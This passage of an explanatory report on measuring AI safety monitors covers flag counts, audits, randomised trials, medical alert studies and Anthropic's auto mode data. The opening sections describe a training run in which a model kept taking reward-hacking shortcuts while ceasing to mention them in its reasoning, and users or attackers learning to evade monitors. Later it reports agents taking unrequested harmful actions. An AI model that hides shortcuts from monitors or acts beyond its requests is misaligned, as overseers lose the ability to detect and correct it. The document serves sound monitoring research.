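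A monitor that reads the reasoning and flags every shortcut mentioned there would have had a sensitivity of 88.8% at the start and 63.6% at the end. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260. Shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention would then have risen from 112 to about 459, and the developer would have seen flags fall by 10%, from 888 to about 801, even though shortcuts had become more common. A developer who counted only hacking-related terms would have seen the 61% fall and might have thought that the penalty had worked very well.

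The penalty is a plausible cause because, in a similar Google run without pressure on the written reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This rules out the simplest alternative, that models naturally write less about shortcuts as training goes on. But the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

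The result is also relevant to the earlier argument by an OpenAI researcher that current models have little control over their written reasoning and so would struggle to hide a plan. Cheng reports that Gemini models generally have more of this control than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more than any other current model. Nobody knew this when that model came out because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. A reassuring result for one company's models may therefore not apply to another's, and training can weaken it even if nobody intends to train against the monitor.

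Google could detect the change because it also examined the solutions. A second monitor that read only the reasoning would also have missed shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention, even if it had played no part in training. Keeping one monitor out of training is sensible, but that monitor needs to use different evidence from the monitor used to penalize the model.

### What a falling flag count can mean

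Developers often have a flag count long before they have an audit, and it is tempting to treat a decline as progress. Suppose that flags in the worked example fall from 2,000 to 1,600 a month. Three different changes could explain this:

| | Correct flags | False flags | Misses | Precision | Sensitivity | Harms that occur |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the change | 800 | 1,200 | 200 | 40% | 80% | 280 |
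| Half of the harmful users leave | 400 | 1,200 | 100 | 25% | 80% | 140 |
| Half of the harmful users the monitor caught learn to evade it | 400 | 1,200 | 600 | 25% | 40% | 640 |
| A third of wrongly flagged users reword their requests | 800 | 800 | 200 | 50% | 80% | 280 |

The number of harms halves under deterrence, more than doubles under evasion and stays the same under the third explanation. Reviewing every flagged case would identify the third explanation, because precision rises under it. The review could not distinguish deterrence from evasion, because both leave 400 correct flags and 1,200 false ones.

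The cleared cases do differ. A random audit of 5,000 of them would find about 5 harmful cases if harmful users had left and about 30 if they had learned to evade the monitor, compared with about 10 before the change. Even a fairly small audit would usually show which change had occurred. Real traffic may contain a mixture of all three changes, in which case the audit would show how many harmful cases the monitor missed but not which users were responsible.

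A flag count is still useful as an alarm. A sudden fall of 20% is a reason to audit sooner, and if a change in the count coincides with an update to the monitor or the AI model, the update may have caused it. But zero flags could mean that misbehaviour has stopped, that it has moved to where the monitor can't detect it, or that the monitor has broken.

### Measurements that do not depend on the current monitor

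To follow these changes, a developer needs some measurements that stay the same when the monitor changes. Medicine is a cautionary example. Boeken and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices that US regulators approved between 2015 and 2020, which found that most evaluations took place before deployment and hardly any afterwards.

One safeguard is a fixed audit stream, meaning a random sample of all traffic that people label by the same rules every month. If the rules have to change, the developer should relabel some older cases so that a stricter definition of harm does not look like an increase in attacks. The developer should also keep audit cases out of training and threshold tuning. Training data can come from a separate sample. If the developer tunes each new monitor on the misses found in the audit, the audit will increasingly cover problems that have already been fixed.

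A second safeguard is to set aside a small group of cases that the monitor scores but never acts on. The developer can use their outcomes to train the next monitor. In the worked example, setting aside a random 5% of traffic allows about 36 extra harms a month. Releasing 5% of all flags at random allows the same number, and the same ethical limits apply.

The developer has to keep this group's data separate. In the earlier example of reviewers who overreact, retraining alternated between estimates of 40% and 0%. If half of the training data came from unchecked commands, the estimates would settle at about 23%. This convergence agrees with *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), which proves that retraining converges under a weaker condition when part of the data does not respond to the model. But 23% is still far below the true untreated risk of 40%, which the monitor would estimate correctly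 only if it were trained on just the unchecked commands.

Choosing who goes in this group involves a trade-off. If the same accounts always go unblocked, attackers may identify them and use them more. If membership changes every week, people carry over habits from weeks when the monitor blocked them. Either way, people in the group may know that the monitor exists and behave more cautiously. The group therefore shows what happens without a block, but not what would happen if the company had no monitor.

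Finally, the developer should test each updated monitor on cases that nobody used to build it. It helps to run the old version on the same cases. Suppose the old monitor had a sensitivity of 80% on last year's attacks but only 60% on newly written ones, while the updated monitor catches 75% of the new ones. The old monitor's sensitivity fell by 20 percentage points on the new attacks, and the update recovered 15 of them. Comparing only the 80% with the 75% would wrongly suggest that the update made the monitor worse.

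Even this comparison uses attacks written before the new monitor went live. It therefore measures the new monitor on data that the old one induced, which Perdomo and colleagues call decoupled performative risk. Once attackers have had time to respond to the new monitor, its sensitivity may fall below 75%, so the developer should repeat the test with new cases some weeks after launch. The developer should also do this when the AI model changes but the monitor does not, since a newly trained model may misbehave in ways that the old test cases do not cover.

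## Measuring whether the monitor reduces harm

A developer can measure whether a monitor makes a product safer by comparing how much harm occurs with and without it. In the worked example, 1,000 of 100,000 cases end in harm without the monitor and 280 with it, a reduction of 72%. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide which of the 2,000 flags were right. It also includes effects that individual verdicts can't capture, such as users dropping a harmful plan because they expect a block, or users no longer reading commands because a monitor is on.

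### Harms averted and people interrupted

The monitor averts 720 harms and interrupts 1,200 harmless cases. If H is the cost of a harm, c the cost of a needless interruption and e the share of flagged harm that the intervention prevents, then:

net benefit = (800 × e × H) − (1,200 × c)

With e at 90%, the monitor is worth having if a harm is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a needless interruption. A weaker intervention raises that figure:

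| Share of flagged harm prevented (e) | Harms averted | Needless interruptions per harm averted |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 720 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 400 | 3 |
| 10% | 80 | 15 |
| 1% | 8 | 150 |

Most people would delay 15 users by a minute to prevent one leaked password, so even the 10% intervention could be worthwhile. But closing 1,200 innocent accounts to stop 720 spam messages would not be worthwhile, even though the monitor is just as accurate.

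A better intervention can also make up for a worse monitor. Out of 1,000 harmful cases, a monitor that catches 80% and sends a warning that works half the time prevents 400 harms. A monitor that catches only 50% but successfully blocks 99% of those prevents 495. If 5% of needless blocks left a system half-updated and caused an outage, the original monitor would create 60 new harms, which its sensitivity and precision would not reflect.

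### Randomising users, teams or weeks

The cleanest comparison is to let the monitor act on its flags for a random half of users. For the other half, it can record flags without acting on them. Unlike randomly releasing individual flagged cases, this changes a user's whole experience of the product, including what they expect to get away with.

The two halves affect each other, which distorts the comparison. Suppose each half would produce 500 harmful cases, but the attackers responsible for 200 of those in the monitored half open new accounts until they are assigned to the unmonitored half. The monitored half now has 300 harmful cases, of which 84 end in harm, and the unmonitored half has 700. The monitor appears to prevent 88% of harm, when giving it to everyone would prevent 72%. Spillover can also make the benefit look smaller. If monitored engineers teach their unmonitored colleagues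 to avoid dangerous commands, and harm in the unmonitored half falls from 500 to 400, the apparent reduction is only 65%.

Social media companies face the same difficulty. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) point out that malicious users could exploit a randomised test of moderation, and that leaving some users unmoderated exposes others to harmful posts. They instead used a dataset of 412 million Facebook comments to compare those scoring just above the thresholds for hiding and deletion with those scoring just below. In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by other participants. Hiding a comment had small effects that could have been due to chance.

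The Facebook study measured rule-breaking by counting how many of a user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted, so a user who learned to evade the classifier would count as reformed. A trial's outcome data should come from a source that the monitor doesn't control.

Evaluators can limit spillover by randomising whole teams or companies. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tool that checks clinicians' notes in 16 Kenyan clinics. They randomised 103 clinicians instead of their patients, because a clinician could not be expected to forget the tool's advice from one patient to the next.

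Grouping has a cost, because cases from the same group tend to have similar outcomes and so provide less information. If each group has m cases and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, then:

effective number of cases = actual number / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If outcomes within a team have a correlation of 0.01, 100,000 cases from 20 equal teams carry about as much information as 2,000 independent cases. Adding teams would help much more than adding cases from the same teams, which would barely help.

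A developer with few teams can switch the monitor on and off for everyone in randomly chosen weeks, then compare each week's users with the next week's. However, users carry habits from one week into the next, long agent tasks span the changes, and an attacker can wait for an unmonitored week.

Introducing the monitor in stages, which medical researchers call a stepped-wedge trial, is often easier to arrange. Suppose ten teams start without the monitor, and each week one more team, chosen at random, receives it. In week five, the developer can compare the five teams that have it with the five that don't, so a new kind of attack that hits all ten teams that week won't distort the result. The developer can also compare each team with its own earlier record. By week ten every team has the monitor, which makes the design easier to defend than a permanent control group. However, because more teams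 have the monitor in later weeks, the developer must separate its effect from anything else that changes over time, such as an upgrade to the agent.

### How many cases a trial needs

The number of cases depends on how common harm is and how much the monitor reduces it. The table gives the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, if cases are independent:

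| Comparison | Harm rates | Cases per group |
|---|---:|---:|
| The worked example, with and without the monitor | 0.28% and 1% | 1,900 |
| The same, with harm 100 times rarer | 0.0028% and 0.01% | 190,000 |
| A monitor that prevents a tenth of all harm | 0.9% and 1% | 150,000 |
| Raising sensitivity from 80% to 84% | 0.244% and 0.28% | 320,000 |

A large AI company handles far more cases than such a trial needs, but finding out how they ended is harder because reviewers have to look for harm equally carefully in both groups. If they read only the cases that triggered an intervention, they will find harm in the monitored group and none in the other. For catastrophic harms, no acceptable trial could be large enough, because a useful result would require several catastrophes.

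A trial is also an inefficient way to choose between two good monitors. The upgrade in the last row prevents 36 more harms per 100,000 cases, but a developer could detect its better sensitivity with a few thousand planted cases.

### Alerts for kidney injury

Hospitals have run several randomised trials of automated alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often overlook. The first large one, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), randomised 6,030 patients at six US hospitals. When doctors opened the record of a patient in the alert group, they saw a pop-up about the injury. For the other patients, the system logged the alert without showing it to doctors.

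The flags almost always identified the condition correctly, because the software applied the standard definition to each patient's blood tests. Only 11 patients turned out not to have it, because of laboratory errors. Doctors also responded to the alerts. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% of the others, and recorded the condition for 70% compared with 63%. But 21.3% of the alert group died, needed dialysis or got worse within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of the others. The 95% interval for the effect of the alerts runs from a 7% reduction in risk to a 13% increase.

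At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the other patients. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap, and the death rate there two years earlier had also been 8.6%. The investigators found that neither extra fluids nor too many alerts explained the gap.

However, the alerts may not have caused these deaths. Only 765 of the patients were at the two hospitals, and the investigators noticed the split between teaching and non-teaching hospitals after seeing the results. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the increase in risk from 82% to 58%. Wilson and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis, which seems right. But it is still a reason not to assume that alerts are harmless. The trial had gone ahead without patients' consent partly because an alert seemed unlikely to affect their welfare.

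The overall result may have been disappointing because the pop-up alerted doctors to a problem without recommending what to do. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) reports a second trial, with 5,060 patients, in which the alerts named drugs that might be damaging the kidneys. Doctors stopped at least one of these drugs within a day for 61.1% of the alert group and 55.9% of the other patients. The combined rate of death, dialysis and worsening injury was 23.1% with alerts and 25.3% without. That difference could be chance, but the data are also compatible with a useful benefit of up to 17%.

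The second trial also shows how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. The rate had been 16.8% among similar patients before the trial. Patients during the pandemic were sicker, so a hospital that compared the alert group with earlier patients would have concluded that alerts made things much worse.

*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested alerts paired with recommended treatments in 2,208 patients in China. Care changed but outcomes did not improve. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies and found no clear difference in deaths, but 16% more dialysis with alerts. Kidney injury was 9% less likely to get worse with alerts, and 15% less likely when the alerts came with treatment advice. The results on worsening differed between the randomised and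 non-randomised studies.

Other warning systems have done better. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) lists a randomised trial on hospital wards in which a warning system reduced deaths by 35.6%, although other improvements at the same hospitals may have contributed. A staggered trial of a different system found no change in deaths. Based on the two trials by Wilson's group, Ellis and colleagues argue that hospitals should test such systems in randomised trials before adopting them widely. The results give AI developers a similar reason to test whether flags reduce harm, particularly when a flag only notifies someone.

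### How a harmful model can look more accurate

Tracking a deployed model's accuracy is a poor substitute for such a trial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer and wants to treat fewer patients. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then stops treating the patients with the worst predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

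With invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones:

| | Slow-growing: survivors | Fast-growing: survivors | All survivors | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone receives radiotherapy | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours receive it | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy, yet the model is now better at separating those who survive from those who don't. Its predictions of poor survival helped cause the deaths they predicted. A hospital that checked only AUROC would judge the new policy an improvement.

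With the same numbers, a model can also save lives while its accuracy falls. Suppose nobody received radiotherapy at first, and 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 30 with fast-growing ones survived. If the hospital then used the model to treat the fast-growing tumours, 20 more patients would live, but AUROC would fall from 0.70 to 0.60. If the hospital withdrew models when their accuracy fell, it would stop using a model that helps patients.

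In simulations with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised AUROC by more than 0.1. They recommend randomising which doctors have access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes.

### Auto mode and manual approval in real sessions

Anthropic compared the harm in real Claude Code sessions under auto mode and manual approval, but did not randomly assign users to the two modes. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant production-level damage, such as deleting rows from a live database.

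Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action at severity level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged as well as on how much harm occurred. Very different situations could produce the same percentages. In these invented examples, the pipeline flags every session with serious harm:

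| Per 10,000 sessions in each mode | Manual: harmful / flagged | Auto mode: harmful / flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both modes are equally safe | 10 / 159 (6.3%) | 10 / 417 (2.4%) |
| Auto mode is six times as safe | 30 / 476 (6.3%) | 5 / 208 (2.4%) |

The first could happen if the pipeline flagged many auto mode sessions because they contained a blocked command, even though the block had prevented any harm. The second could happen if it flagged many manual sessions for alarming commands that the user had approved for good reasons. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of all sessions in each mode that the pipeline flagged, along with an audit of unflagged sessions, since the pipeline and auto mode's classifier may miss the same harms.

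Users also chose their own mode, so the harm rates may differ because the work did. Suppose serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that touch live systems and 1% of other flagged sessions, in either mode. If 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto mode sessions touched live systems, the harm rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. If the shares were instead 20% and 50%, and serious harm were still ten times as likely in sessions that touch live systems, auto mode would have to cut the rate of serious harm to about a fifth in both kinds of work to produce Anthropic's figures.

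Either pattern is plausible. If people follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, the manual group will contain more of the dangerous work. But auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption, which gives each session more opportunities to go wrong. The direction of Anthropic's result is believable, since auto mode also blocked far more dangerous commands than people did in the experiment with paid testers, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

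It is also unclear how much people reviewed in the manual sessions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. Anthropic's figures don't compare auto mode with having no checks, so they don't measure its benefit for people who would otherwise work without them.

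When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it could have learned more by changing the default for a random half of accounts first. Users could still have switched modes, so a fair comparison would include all accounts in both groups, whatever mode they used. Suppose the new default raised the share of sessions in auto mode from 30% to 80% and reduced serious harms from 10 to 8 per 10,000 sessions. If it affected harm only by moving sessions into auto mode, the whole reduction came from the half of all sessions that moved, so auto mode averted 4 serious harms per 10,000 of those sessions.

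### Why developers still need accuracy figures

An outcome trial measures the combined effect of the monitor and the intervention. If the intervention does no damage and the monitor changes nothing else, the share of all harm prevented is the monitor's sensitivity times e. A 40% reduction could come from a monitor that catches 80% of harm and a warning that works half the time, or from a monitor that catches 44% and a block that works 90% of the time. The trial result can't distinguish these cases, although the developer should replace the warning in the first and improve the monitor in the second.

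In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) used a machine-learning score to find 180 patients at risk of kidney injury and sent a specialist early to a random half. Moderate or severe injury followed in 19% of the patients with an early consultation and 13% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate among the others was close to the 12% predicted from earlier studies, so the score had performed about as expected. But doctors fully followed only 41% of the early specialists' advice on drugs and fluids, compared with 68% in ordinary consultations.

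Churpek and colleagues conclude that the score did not fail and that hospitals should pair it with interventions that reliably change treatment. Their trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but they cite a larger trial that supports their conclusion. In that trial, doctors used a urine test to identify surgical patients at risk and followed a set of kidney-protecting measures, and moderate or severe kidney injury fell from 22.3% to 14.4%.

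In the Kenyan trial, good advice also did not clearly lead to better outcomes. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI tool's most serious alerts and rated about 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5%. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, though this difference could also be due to chance. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit in such a setting.

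A trial can measure the monitor's accuracy separately from the intervention's effect if the monitor also scores the control group silently. As in a shadow run, the flagged control cases can be used to calculate the monitor's precision. Comparing them with the flagged cases in the intervention group shows how well the intervention works. Churpek and colleagues could evaluate their score partly because some patients with high scores went untreated.

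Silent scoring doesn't keep the results from going out of date. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patients in July 2025 and appeared in *Nature Medicine* about a year later. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which several generations of models had superseded by publication. It also describes a clinician in Nairobi who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. One such case is compatible with a small average benefit or none, and the trial doesn't show how often a newer model would help in this way.

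A developer can test a new monitor on planted cases within days, then multiply its sensitivity by the e from the last trial to predict the share of harm it will prevent. If sensitivity rises from 80% to 90% and e stays at 90%, that share should rise from 72% to 81%. But the newly caught cases may be harder to stop, and the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues suggest that e can change with the agent's model. A small randomised comparison after each major change would keep the estimate of e current.
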